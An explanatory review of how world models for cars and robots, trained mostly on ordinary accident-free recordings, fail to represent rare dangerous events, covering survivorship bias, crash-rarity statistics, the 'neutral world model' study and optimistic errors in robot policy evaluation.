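# Whether world models trained on ordinary data represent rare dangerous events

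## World models, latents and the scarcity of recorded accidents

A world model is a machine-learning system that compresses what a machine senses into an internal state and predicts how that state will change, usually given an action the machine might take. Engineers use world models to let cars and robots try out actions in simulation before carrying them out, to train control software on simulated experience, and to test existing software. In the survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. They credit its modern form to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber, who showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by its own model.

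Most world models learn from ordinary data, meaning recordings of normal driving, housework or robot work that nobody selected for accidents or failures. These recordings rarely show collisions, injuries or fires, so it is unclear whether the models' internal states reliably represent rare dangerous states. A rare dangerous state is a situation in which serious harm is happening or imminent and which seldom or never appears in the training data.

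### From camera image to predicted future

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, about 13 metres a second, towards a pedestrian standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead. The front camera produces a stream of images, each containing several hundred thousand numbers even at low resolution. The first part of the world model, the encoder, turns the recent images into a latent, a list of numbers that serves as the model's internal state. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers. Training determines what they track, and if it goes well, some combination of them varies with the pedestrian's position and direction of walking.

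The dynamics model takes the latent and an action, such as "hold speed" or "brake", and predicts the latent a fraction of a second later. Repeatedly feeding the prediction back in with the next action produces a predicted future, called a rollout. Thirty steps of a tenth of a second cover the three seconds before the car reaches the pedestrian. A planner, the software that picks the car's actions, can run one rollout for holding speed and another for braking, and compare them.

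In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of the safety literature, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the encoder as zₜ = e(hₜ), where hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to time t. The simplest dynamics model is then a probability distribution p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) over the next latent, given the current latent and an action. They stress that z is only a learned summary of the history and need not equal the physical state. Whether the summary is good enough depends on the question it is used to answer.

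Researchers test what a latent contains by training a probe, a small classifier that takes latents as input. For example, they might train it to distinguish latents from recordings labelled as having a pedestrian in the car's path from latents from recordings labelled as having none. If the probe does well on new recordings, the latents carry that information, but if it does badly, the information may be absent or in a form the probe cannot extract. The encoder is usually frozen during probing, meaning its weights do not change, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them on new labelled data.

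Some world models output video. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts GAIA-1 among the pioneers for driving scenes. GAIA-1 predicts the next state in latent space, and a second network renders the result as images. An engineer can watch the video and see whether the car hits a pedestrian.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predict representations instead of pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a large JEPA built at Meta. During training, the system hides patches of a video, and an encoder and a predictor learn together to predict the hidden patches' representations, which a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full video. Because the training error is the distance between representations, the model can ignore details it cannot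 predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and keep those it can, such as the path of a moving object.

Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and trained a dynamics model on top of it with less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms then picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps a frozen encoder of the same family and scales the dynamics model to billions of parameters. It chooses actions by how close their predicted latents come to the latent of a goal image.

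A latent-only model produces no video, so identifying danger in its predictions requires a probe or some other classifier. Video is easier to inspect, but Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images may conceal causal and physical errors. In both kinds of model, the prediction can only be as good as the latent it starts from. Assran and colleagues write that their own robot model's abilities "fundamentally depend on the information captured" by the encoder.

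### Four places where a danger can be lost

If the pedestrian steps into the road and the system rates holding speed as safe, the error may have arisen at any of four points.

1. **The sensor does not record it.** The pedestrian is behind a parked van, or in darkness that the camera cannot penetrate.
2. **The encoder drops it.** The pedestrian is in the image, but the latent comes out the same as it would for a post at the kerb.
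3. **The dynamics model does not predict it.** The latent registers a pedestrian walking towards the road, but in the rollout the pedestrian stops, or fades away, and the car drives on.
4. **The classifier reading the latent misses it.** The predicted latent does differ from that of a safe future, but the classifier labels it safe anyway.

These points correspond roughly to the first four of six stages in Wang and colleagues' framework. The last two cover the execution of actions and later updates to the system. The framework puts training data and live sensor input in a single stage, but it helps to separate them. Training data have poor coverage when they leave out situations, actions or outcomes the model will be asked about. Poor coverage can cause a loss at the encoder, the dynamics model or the classifier, but it doesn't affect whether a camera records a pedestrian.

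No component that reads only the latent can recover information lost at the encoder. If two histories, one with a pedestrian about to step out and one without, produce the same latent, every such component must give the same answer for both. Wang and colleagues call this aliasing and point out that it can go unnoticed, because two histories may be equivalent for predicting the task's reward and still differ in the one fact needed to choose a safe action. A loss at the classifier is much easier to repair, since the latents do differ and a better classifier may be enough. The same missed pedestrian might therefore call for another sensor, a retrained encoder, more training for the dynamics model or just some extra labels, and the failure alone is not enough to determine which.

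### How many hours of driving contain one accident

Accidents must be rare in recordings of ordinary driving. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), estimates that 16,750 people died on American roads in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one per 98 million miles. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 3.3 million hours, or some 370 years, of uninterrupted video per death.

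Pedestrian deaths are rarer. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) puts them at 6,529 of the 36,640 road deaths in 2025, when the overall rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. This implies about 0.2 pedestrian deaths per 100 million miles, or one in 17 million hours of driving. Crashes of all severities combined are far more common. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers reports from 2014 to 2017, gives a mean of about 500,000 miles between crashes for conventional vehicles. That figure is old and reliable only to an order of magnitude.

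The last column of the table compares these hours with OpenDV-2K, a large public collection of driving video. The collection holds 2,059 hours, 1,747 from YouTube and 312 from public datasets, according to the survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024).

| Event | Miles per event | Hours of video at 30 mph | Collections the size of OpenDV-2K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any crash (older estimate) | 500,000 | 17,000 | 8 |
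| Any road death | 98 million | 3.3 million | 1,600 |
| Pedestrian death | 510 million | 17 million | 8,300 |

The speed is a guess, and a lower one means more hours of driving per road death, nearly 10 million at 10 miles an hour. Cameras would record deaths more often than this suggests, because a crash between two cars would appear on both cars' cameras and a camera also films accidents that involve only other people. Neither effect changes the estimate by orders of magnitude.

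nuScenes, a standard dataset for training and testing driving models, is much smaller than OpenDV-2K. *nuScenes* (2019) describes 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about five and a half hours in all, which its makers picked by hand from 15 hours and 242 kilometres of driving in Boston and Singapore. They looked for interesting scenes, with dense traffic or varied weather for instance. But at one crash per 500,000 miles, the chance that those 242 kilometres held even one crash was about 1 in 3,300. NAVSIM, a third common resource, is a benchmark for planning whose evaluator scores candidate trajectories in driving scenes. All three consist almost exclusively of collision-free driving, as *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) observes.

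General video collections are larger, but still too small to make up for the rarity of fatal accidents by size alone. Even if all of the million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2 were ordinary driving, we would expect them to include only about a third of one road death. People upload crashes because they are unusual, however, so internet video is not a random sample of life. The shortage is of recordings, not accidents, since about a hundred people died on American roads every day in 2025.

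### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) named the general problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. When the events of interest are very rare and there are very many variables, most of the available data contain almost no information about those events, and what little there is is hidden among normal data. The problem gets worse as a system becomes safer, because it generates fewer dangerous events to learn from. In safety-critical perception, they note, ordinary examples often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing a dataset can usually handle only ratios below a thousand to one.

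Their mathematical argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a network's weights. Training estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of samples. They split the samples into ordinary ones, A, and safety-critical ones, B, and assume that the contributions from A average to zero. Setting every contribution from A to zero then gives the same expected gradient as averaging over all the samples, but with less variance. If the typical size of a sample's contribution does not depend on whether it belongs to B, averaging over all the samples gives a variance at least 10ʳ times as large, where the rarity r is −log₁₀ of the probability of B. For one-in-a-million events that is a factor of at least a million, which makes the useful signal very hard to distinguish from noise.

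The theorem fits a world model only loosely. It assumes that ordinary samples contribute nothing on average, whereas a world model must predict every frame and gets nearly all of its training signal from ordinary ones. But averaging can also hide a world model's errors on dangerous frames. If one frame in a million is dangerous and the model's error on those frames is ten times its error on the rest, its average error is only nine parts in a million higher than if it predicted all frames equally well. Such a small difference has little effect on training, and an engineer watching the average would have little reason to notice it.

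In an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argued that crashes alone may not be enough to train a driving system. They argued that near misses should also count as rare events, because the system has to learn from both the penalty of a crash and the successful escape.

### Why the danger has to be in the model

A planner compares rollouts, so braking has no advantage over holding speed if the pedestrian is unharmed in both predicted futures. In Liu and Feng's example of a jaywalker, a small error in predicting the path leads to either a missed alarm and an accident or a false alarm and needlessly timid driving. Two metrics measure these errors in world models. Collision recall is the share of real collisions for which the predicted future also contains a collision, and the false collision rate is the share of safe recordings for which the predicted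 future contains one. Both are needed because a model that always predicted a collision would have perfect recall but a false collision rate of 100%.

More ambitious safety proposals also depend on world models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, built from three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects mathematically, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification within the model. The paper uses "world model" broadly. Its scale of options includes models that human experts audit in full and models formally derived from physical law, and it ranks a trained black-box simulator one step above having no model.

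Whatever its type, the model must describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. In a hand-built simulator, the rule "no collisions" is easy to state because a collision is two shapes overlapping. A latent contains no shapes, so somebody must supply a classifier that maps latents to "collision" or "no collision", and the rule then forbids only what that classifier detects as a collision. If the encoder or the dynamics model fails to represent the danger, a verifier could validly prove that the car never hits anyone in the model, but the proof would be weak evidence that the car is safe on the road.

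Dalrymple and colleagues allow for error in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proven safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90% for ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps. But ε is hard to know. The bound has to hold in the states that the new system will reach, and an error rate measured on ordinary driving can be tiny even if the model gets nearly every collision wrong. A planner that isn't penalized for collisions will also collide more often than the human drivers in the recordings.

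Researchers in this area do not claim that such models are ready. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and calls them challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents learned models that can be formally analyzed as a vision for the next generation of agents. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that developers do not typically design current models to represent safety-relevant meaning explicitly, so constraints and operating limits are often left out of the model.

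### Four views

One can accept all of this and still disagree about where the main trouble lies and what to do about it. Four views are worth separating:

- The data hide how dangerous moments end: recordings do contain close calls, but almost only those that ended safely (survivorship bias), so the model learns that close calls end well.
- Broad pretraining already supplies what is needed: very large and varied video collections give the latent enough general knowledge of motion and people to register danger, and a little labelled data is enough to read it out.
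- Training objectives and sensors decide what the latent keeps: more recordings will not help if the objective lets the encoder discard the crucial detail, or if the sensor never captured it.
- A system can be made safe around an unreliable latent: engineers can add protections such as a latent safety filter, a monitor that reads the latent and a proposed action and replaces the action if it predicts harm, along with checks for when the latent itself deserves no trust.

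## The view that the data hide how dangerous moments end

On the first of the four views, world models fail on dangerous events mainly because of survivorship bias. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a preprint that a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison released in November 2026, makes the fullest case for this view. The team points out that the drivers and safety operators who record driving data resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so the recordings seldom show what happens when nobody brakes or swerves in time.

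### Rarity and selection

The recordings have two problems that are easy to confuse. They contain few dangerous moments (rarity), and the ones they do contain are a biased sample of how such moments can end (selection).

Suppose an engineer searches a million hours of driving for every moment when a pedestrian steps out, and trains a model on those clips alone. Such moments are no longer rare in the training data, but the selection is as bad as before, because nearly all the clips end with the car stopping short of the pedestrian. The model may even learn more strongly the false lesson that these moments end safely. Liu and Feng wanted driving systems to learn from near misses as well as crashes, and near misses are easier to collect, but on their own they never show a model the crash that was avoided.

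The driver's action ended the danger in those clips, and a world model usually receives the action as an input. In principle, the model could learn that braking for a pedestrian ends safely without predicting that holding speed does too. The case for this view depends on whether models trained on ordinary data learn that difference.

### A worked example

A driving log might contain 1,000 moments in which a pedestrian steps into the road. In 998 of them, the driver brakes and nobody is hurt. In the other two, the driver keeps going, and in one of those the car hits the pedestrian.

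| What the driver did | Moments | Collisions | Collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braked | 998 | 0 | 0% |
| Continued | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| All moments | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

A model that ignores the action can learn only the bottom row, so it predicts a 0.1% chance of collision whatever the car does. This matches the log, and an engineer who checked it against more driving of the same kind would find no error. But the model is useless for planning. It assigns braking and continuing the same risk, so a planner would choose to continue because that gets the car to its destination sooner, even though drivers who actually continued collided 500 times as often as the model predicts.

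No driving model ignores the action completely, because the action determines how the camera's view shifts in every frame, and training constantly corrects mistakes about that. But the action's effect on whether the car hits somebody shows up in only two of the 1,000 moments. If we score the collision forecasts by squared error, always predicting 0.1% gives a total error of 0.999 over the whole log, and using the action correctly lowers it to 0.5. Learning the most important fact in the data therefore reduces the total error by only about 0.5 over 1,000 moments, which are themselves a tiny part of the model's training.

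Statisticians call averaging over a variable in this way marginalizing. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) list "action-marginalized" errors as one of three kinds of hallucination, meaning rollouts that look fluent but drift from what would really happen. They propose that hallucinations concentrate where the training data cover a combination of state and action poorly. A car holding its speed with a pedestrian in the road is such a combination.

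A model that does use the action must estimate the collision rate from only two drivers who continued, one of whom collided, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. With a hundred times as much data, there would be 200 drivers who continued and 100 collisions, and the interval would shrink to roughly 43% to 57%. The model that ignores the action would still predict 0.1%, however much more driving of the same kind it was trained on.

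Drivers also don't choose at random between braking and continuing. Those who continue may mostly do so because the pedestrian has seen them and is waiting, a detail too fine for the camera to record. In the log, pedestrians would then tend to stop when the car holds speed. A model could learn to predict that they will, and a larger log would only make it more confident in that prediction.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) state in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that predicting from a logged action gives the effect of choosing that action only if the action carries no information about the world beyond what the recorded history contains. Real driving offers no direct check because each episode happens under only one action, so they had to use a simulator to run the same scene twice with the car behaving differently.

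### The neutral world model study

The Wisconsin team looked for this bias in two published driving models, Vista and GEM, which generate video of what a car's camera would record if the car followed a given path. They took 100 videos of accidents involving the camera car from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident footage. For each video, they started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the annotated moment of impact. The models received a single starting frame and the path the camera car actually took, but no information about how anyone else would move. Each model generated one 25-frame video per start.

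All the real videos end in a collision, so a faithful model should predict more collisions as its starting point moves closer to impact. Half a second before impact, it should predict nearly all of them, because most drivers need longer than that to react. At the 30 miles an hour of the earlier pedestrian example, the car would be less than seven metres from the point of impact.

The team compared Vista and GEM with their own model, which they call a neutral world model because they meant it to lean towards neither safe nor dangerous outcomes. They also ran all three models on clips without collisions, 50 from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes, to count false alarms.

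| Model | Collision recall, 0.5 s before impact | False collision rate, MM-AU | False collision rate, nuScenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

Recall for Vista and GEM rose as the starting point moved closer to impact, but it stayed low at all four starting points. The team argues that the uncertainty of long forecasts cannot explain the low recall, because the two models missed about nine in ten collisions even when they started half a second before impact.

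They then sorted the missing collisions by how the generated video avoided them:

- The camera car left the path it had been given, for example by slowing or stopping.
- The gap never closed, either because the other vehicle moved in step with the camera car or because the scene froze or broke down.
- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user faded out of the picture.

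In both models, the most common outcome was that the camera car left its path. Nearly two-thirds of all scenes ended either that way or with the gap to the other road user never closing. In roughly a quarter, the other road user swerved, sped up or vanished. In one recorded crash, a van crosses the camera car's path and the two collide. In Vista's version, the van disappears, and in GEM's, the camera car stops. In another recorded crash, the camera car runs into the back of the car ahead. Vista's version has the lead car keeping pace with the camera car, while GEM's has it accelerating away.

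### How the team trained the neutral model

The neutral model starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a general-purpose video generator. The team trained it on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 show crashes and 1,745 show calm driving from earlier parts of accident videos. Turns were scarce, so the team repeated each turning clip five times. Crashes then made up 41% of the training samples.

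They also changed the training error. The usual error for a video model weights every part of the picture equally, so background such as road, buildings and sky dominates it, and the few patches that show whether there is a crash hardly count. In the second of two training stages, the team added weight to the parts of the latent covered by boxes drawn around road users. Everything else kept a weight of one, so the model still had to get the background right.

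To test the effect of the extra weight, they prescribed new paths for a vehicle or pedestrian in 158 nuScenes scenes, some leading into a conflict and some avoiding one. The full model placed road users closer to their prescribed positions than a version trained without the extra weight did. The improvement was largest for pedestrians, who occupy the fewest pixels. Sideways movement in the generated videos was 0.96 times the prescribed movement for vehicles and 0.84 times for pedestrians. The experiment tested whether the model can generate a dangerous event that somebody has specified, which is easier than predicting one.

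Performance on routine driving did not drop noticeably, and the neutral model matched or beat the other two on standard realism scores. However, it takes about 23 seconds to generate one 25-frame video on a single graphics processor, which is still too slow to steer a moving car.

### Choosing between two actions

To test whether better predictions lead to better choices, the team had the neutral model and Vista each generate a video for two candidate paths, and applied the same scoring rule to both. Software detects road users in the generated video and estimates how close they come. A predicted clearance of half a metre or less cuts the score sharply, especially if it occurs early. The rest of the score covers warning time, progress and comfort.

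For one set of choices, the team picked 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving policies (programs that choose a car's path) disagreed and NAVSIM's evaluator scored one path above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Choosing with Vista's videos gave an average score of 0.637, and choosing with the neutral model's videos gave 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959, while choosing at random would have scored between 0.48 and 0.58, given how the team selected the scenes. By a rough calculation from these averages, the neutral model led to the better path in about four scenes out of five and Vista in about three out of five. This improvement is much smaller than the jump in collision recall from 9% to 86%.

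In the other test, someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a research van on a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. Some of the six trials had snow on the ground, and in some the dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle. The team chose five frames from each trial before the dummy began to cross and five after. They counted the human driver's action as the correct choice, which was to continue before the crossing began and to brake after.

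Before the crossing, Vista chose correctly in all 30 frames and the neutral model in 27. After the crossing had begun, the neutral model chose to brake in all 30 frames and Vista in only nine. In one of these frames, continuing scored 0.06 and braking 0.98 based on the neutral model's videos. Based on Vista's videos, continuing scored 0.75 and braking 0.59, because Vista generated a video in which the dummy stayed at about the same distance while the van drove on.

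These results are encouraging, but the test was small. Frames from the same trial resemble one another, so the 60 frames amount to far fewer than 60 independent observations. The van also approached at only two to four metres a second, roughly a jogger's speed. But the team had not trained either model on footage from this van, so the neutral model's advantage is not confined to dashcam videos.

### Do missing endings explain the gap?

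The gap between Vista's 9% and the neutral model's 86% is too large to be due to chance. With 100 scenes, the 95% intervals run from about 5% to 16% for Vista and from about 78% to 91% for the neutral model. Labelling errors are also an unlikely explanation. People judged by eye whether each video contained a collision, so they could disagree about blurry or broken footage, but they saw the videos in random order without the model names. Some may still have recognised a model by its visual style, but only a very large bias would produce a gap of more than 70 points.

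The difference in training is a more serious problem. The neutral model had trained on thousands of MM-AU videos before the team tested it on others from the same collection, whereas the team used Vista and GEM as released. So the neutral model had an advantage on this kind of footage, apart from having seen crashes. It had also trained on paths that software estimated from the MM-AU videos, and the team obtained the test paths the same way.

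The team does not report a simple control, the same model trained on nuScenes and the calm MM-AU clips without the crashes. If that model's recall had stayed near 10%, missing endings would be the obvious explanation. The team also does not report collision recall without the extra weight on road users, so part of the improvement may come from the training objective, which the third of the four views treats as the main issue.

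It is also unclear whether the neutral model is really neutral. Its calm MM-AU clips come from the earliest part of each video, well before anything goes wrong, and the collision-free MM-AU clips in the test also come from outside the crash. When the MM-AU training clips show a vehicle looming close ahead, a crash nearly always follows, which is selection in the opposite direction. A model could get high recall and a low false collision rate by learning that a looming vehicle in dashcam footage means a crash, without working out whether the two paths will meet.

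Starting from a single still image makes this shortcut more likely, because the image doesn't show how fast anyone is moving. To rule it out, we would want footage from similar cameras of close calls that ended safely. The dummy trials hint at what might happen. All three of the neutral model's mistakes came in the last frame before the dummy began to cross. There were only six such frames, so the model braked unnecessarily in half of the most ambiguous moments. The team is right that this is the safer error, but the behavior is still fairly far from neutral.

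Survivorship bias could explain the most common failure of Vista and GEM, in which the camera car leaves the path it was given. In the recordings, cars with an obstacle just ahead brake, so the models may generate braking even when the given path continues. But models that follow paths loosely in every scene would produce the same videos. The study does not compare how closely each model keeps to its path in calm and dangerous scenes, which would help to separate these explanations. The quarter or so of scenes in which another road user swerves or vanishes is better evidence for the view, since poor steering of the camera car would not explain it.

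Recall is also measured from one generated video per scene, and these models' outputs vary randomly. A recall of 9% could mean that Vista predicts a collision in nine of every 100 scenes and would never predict one in the other 91. It could also mean that every scene has a 9% chance of producing one. In that case, Vista would still greatly underestimate the danger, but 20 videos of the same scene would include at least one collision about 85% of the time, which a cautious planner could use.

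The study scored finished videos, so it does not directly measure what the latents contain. But the team kept the neutral model's image encoders frozen and changed only the parts that generate the future, so the model learned about crashes from latents that were available before it had seen any. If the 86% reflects real foresight and not the shortcut described above, the encoder had kept enough of the scene to predict crashes, and the failure was in the dynamics. That would be easier to fix than a problem in the encoder. It would also mean that survivorship bias can damage a model's predictions without affecting how it represents the present.

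### Optimistic errors in robot policy evaluation

Researchers can test the same idea in robotics without accidents. Developers want to know how often a policy, the program that controls a robot, will succeed at a task, and running it inside a world model is cheaper than running it on a real robot. Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. If missing endings are the problem, world models trained on these datasets should overestimate success, especially for actions that fail.

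*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) reports this pattern in an early version of a system now called WorldGym. The researchers ran a robot policy both in LIBERO, a conventional simulator, and in their world model, then added random noise to the policy's actions so that it behaved in ways absent from the world model's training data.

| Policy | Success in the simulator | Success in the world model |
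| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar, LIBERO-Spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Familiar, LIBERO-Object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| Familiar, LIBERO-Goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| Familiar, LIBERO-Long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Small amount of noise | 9% | 50% |
| Medium amount of noise | 6% | 28% |
| Large amount of noise | 0% | 12% |

The world model was too pessimistic about the familiar policy, putting its 47% success rate at 16%, and too optimistic about the noisy ones, putting one with a 9% success rate at 50%. Its training data included runs of the familiar policy, presumably with some of that policy's many failures, but no runs of the noisy ones. This is what one would expect if optimism appears where the outcomes of an action are missing from the data. General optimism doesn't fit these figures, and neither does a tendency to make estimates near the average. The estimates for the noisy policies are imprecise,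 with standard errors of about 15 percentage points.

The world model still ranked the noisy policies in the right order. The abstract of a later version, *WorldGym*, emphasises how strongly success in the world model correlates with success on real robots. A strong correlation is enough to choose the better of two policies, but not to tell whether either is safe to use, because a model can rank policies perfectly while overestimating how well every one of them performs.

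Other groups have since measured this optimism more directly. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the starting scene the same but alters successful robot actions so that they should fail, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early. It defines optimism bias as the share of these cases in which the world model still predicts success. The paper's explanation closely resembles the worked example, in that the starting scene alone suggests success because similar scenes nearly always ended that way in training, and the action's effect on the prediction can be too weak to change it.

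They also compared models before and after extra training on successful demonstrations. In the smaller version of a model called DreamDojo, this raised the rate of completed tasks under normal actions from 14% to 92%, while the score for predicting failures correctly fell from 48.7 to 23.1. In the larger version, the failure score was 12.8 both before and after. The extra training clearly did not teach either model about failure, but it is less certain that it made the smaller one worse. The larger model's score did not fall, and a model that completes only 14% of tasks when the actions are right will predict some failures correctly just because it rarely predicts success.

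World models can also be too optimistic when the scene changes and the policy stays the same. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate drops sharply, such as when somebody moves a basket a little further away. In one simulator, 95.2% of the responses from seven world models understated this drop. A developer relying on these models would think the policy works under a wider range of conditions than it does.

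If missing outcomes cause these errors, adding those outcomes to the training data should reduce the errors, and two results suggest that it does. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes baseline models that predicted success after failed grasps, mostly for policies that seldom succeed. Additional training on counterfactual examples cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. *PlayWorld* (2026) trains on data from a robot that plays with objects on its own, so nobody has filtered the recordings for success. Its predicted success rates for 18 policies had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones.

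The strongest evidence against blaming the data alone comes from *dWorldEval* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper agrees that models trained on successful demonstrations tend to ignore bad actions and "hallucinate successful outcomes", but it calls the bottleneck "fundamentally architectural". Many robot world models are video generators to which engineers have added the action as a side input. These generators have already learned strong patterns of how videos continue, which often override the action. dWorldEval instead converts images, words and actions into tokens of the same kind and processes them together, so every part of the predicted image can draw directly on the action.

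The dWorldEval study compared its model with three earlier ones, all trained on the same LIBERO data: 5,500 expert demonstrations and 1,000 failed attempts. It measured how much the changes between frames in each predicted video differed from those in the true one. This error rose from 0.347 on successful runs to 0.650 on failed ones for WorldGym, from 0.423 to 0.701 for WorldEval, and from 0.334 to 0.416 for Ctrl-World, but only from 0.315 to 0.352 for dWorldEval. In one example, WorldGym turned a missed grasp into a successful pickup. The abstract of the conference version, *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*, describes current architectures as struggling even when their training data are enriched with failures.

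This counts against the idea that recording the missing endings is enough by itself. It doesn't refute the view, since all four models were trained on failures and nobody tested versions trained without them. Failures made up about 15% of the training set, which was enough for dWorldEval to predict failed runs almost as accurately as successful ones. A larger share might have helped the three older designs.

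## The view that broad pretraining already supplies what is needed

Most of what happens in a car crash also happens elsewhere. Objects approach one another in ball games, knock together in kitchens, and bend or break when dropped. A model that has learned from enough general video may be able to combine these events to represent a kind of collision it has rarely seen. Developers would then need driving data mainly to adapt the model to cars and roads, plus a few labelled accidents to identify which of its latents represent danger.

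### Building a collision from familiar parts

Suppose there are ten kinds of road user, ten ways to approach the car and ten ways of making contact. These combine into 1,000 kinds of collision, but a model that learns the parts separately has to learn only 30, and each part is more common than any combination that includes it. The model could learn how pedestrians step off a kerb from ordinary driving, and use sports footage to learn what happens when a moving mass hits a person.

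Learning the parts separately helps less if they affect one another. A lorry and a bicycle can approach a junction along the same path, but hitting one is very different from hitting the other, so a model can't learn about contact without learning what is making it. The argument is therefore stronger for the seconds before a crash than for the crash itself. Those seconds matter most for planning, which mainly requires predicting that contact is coming. But general knowledge of motion isn't enough to predict what people will do. Footage of ball games, for example, is little help in predicting whether a pedestrian will stop at the kerb, because that depends on how people behave in traffic.

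Researchers can test recombination by withholding some combinations from training. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) does this with driving video from Tokyo. The training clips include turns at night and straight driving by day, but no turns by day. The model then receives seven frames of a daytime turn and generates the next 30. Researchers could apply the same design to accidents by training a model on collisions between cars and on pedestrians crossing safely, then testing it on collisions with pedestrians. That would be a harder test, because daylight barely changes how a car turns.

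General video also contains real crashes. If a broadly pretrained model predicts a crash correctly, it may have combined familiar parts or it may have seen many similar crashes. The difference hardly matters for common accidents, but only combining familiar parts would help the model predict an accident nobody has filmed.

### Adapting a general model to driving

Developers often start from a video generator trained on a huge, loosely filtered internet collection. They continue its training on driving video and add an input for the car's path. One way to add it is to freeze the main network and train a side branch, called a ControlNet, that feeds the path into it. For their robot arms, Assran and colleagues instead froze a general encoder and trained a new dynamics model on top. In either case, the developer hopes to keep the general knowledge while teaching the model about one domain.

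According to *MAD* (2026), Vista, GEM and the neutral world model all began as Stable Video Diffusion (SVD). The developers of Vista and GEM fine-tuned SVD on OpenDV driving video, which took about 25,000 GPU-hours for Vista and 50,000 for GEM. Despite the shared general pretraining, the neutral model, which had also trained on crashes, was the only one of the three in the Wisconsin study to predict most of the collisions. Whatever SVD had learned about colliding objects was not enough for Vista or GEM to predict crashes.

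SVD may have represented collisions until fine-tuning on safe driving suppressed them. The team did not test SVD itself, so its results can't rule this out. But *MAD* also describes general video generators, before any adaptation, as tending to reproduce the most common patterns of motion even when different motion would fit the scene. If so, broad pretraining has a problem similar to that of driving logs.

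A weaker version of the view, that broad pretraining reduces the amount of accident footage a model needs, is more plausible. The crash clips in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* contain about 155,000 frames, or a little over four hours of video at ten frames a second. That is very little footage for such a large improvement, and general pretraining may be why it was enough. Training the same network on the same clips from random starting weights would test this.

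### The Waymo World Model

One industrial example is the Waymo World Model, which the driverless taxi company Waymo announced in February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that generates photorealistic environments a user can move through. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to generate the outputs of its cars' sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The company contrasts this with the usual practice of training a simulator from scratch on a fleet's own recordings, which limits the simulator to what the fleet has experienced.

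Engineers can start a simulation from a recorded drive or from ordinary dashcam footage, and control it in three ways:

- Driving actions set what the simulated car does, including routes that the real car never took.
- Scene layouts set the roads, traffic signals and behavior of other road users.
- Text prompts change the weather or time of day, or describe a whole new scene.

Waymo shows simulations of a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a drive out of a fire, an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Its examples of safety-critical events include a reckless driver leaving the road, a car ahead driving into tree branches, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. None of the captions describes the simulated car hitting a person or another vehicle. The announcement contains demonstrations but no measurements of accuracy, such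 as collision recall or false collision rate.

A convincing generated tornado shows that the model represents what tornadoes look like, but not that it would assign the right probability to an unprompted tornado or correctly predict what the wind would do to a car. Tornado videos are also common online, so the example is weak evidence that the model can recombine what it has learned beyond showing a familiar event as Waymo's sensors would record it.

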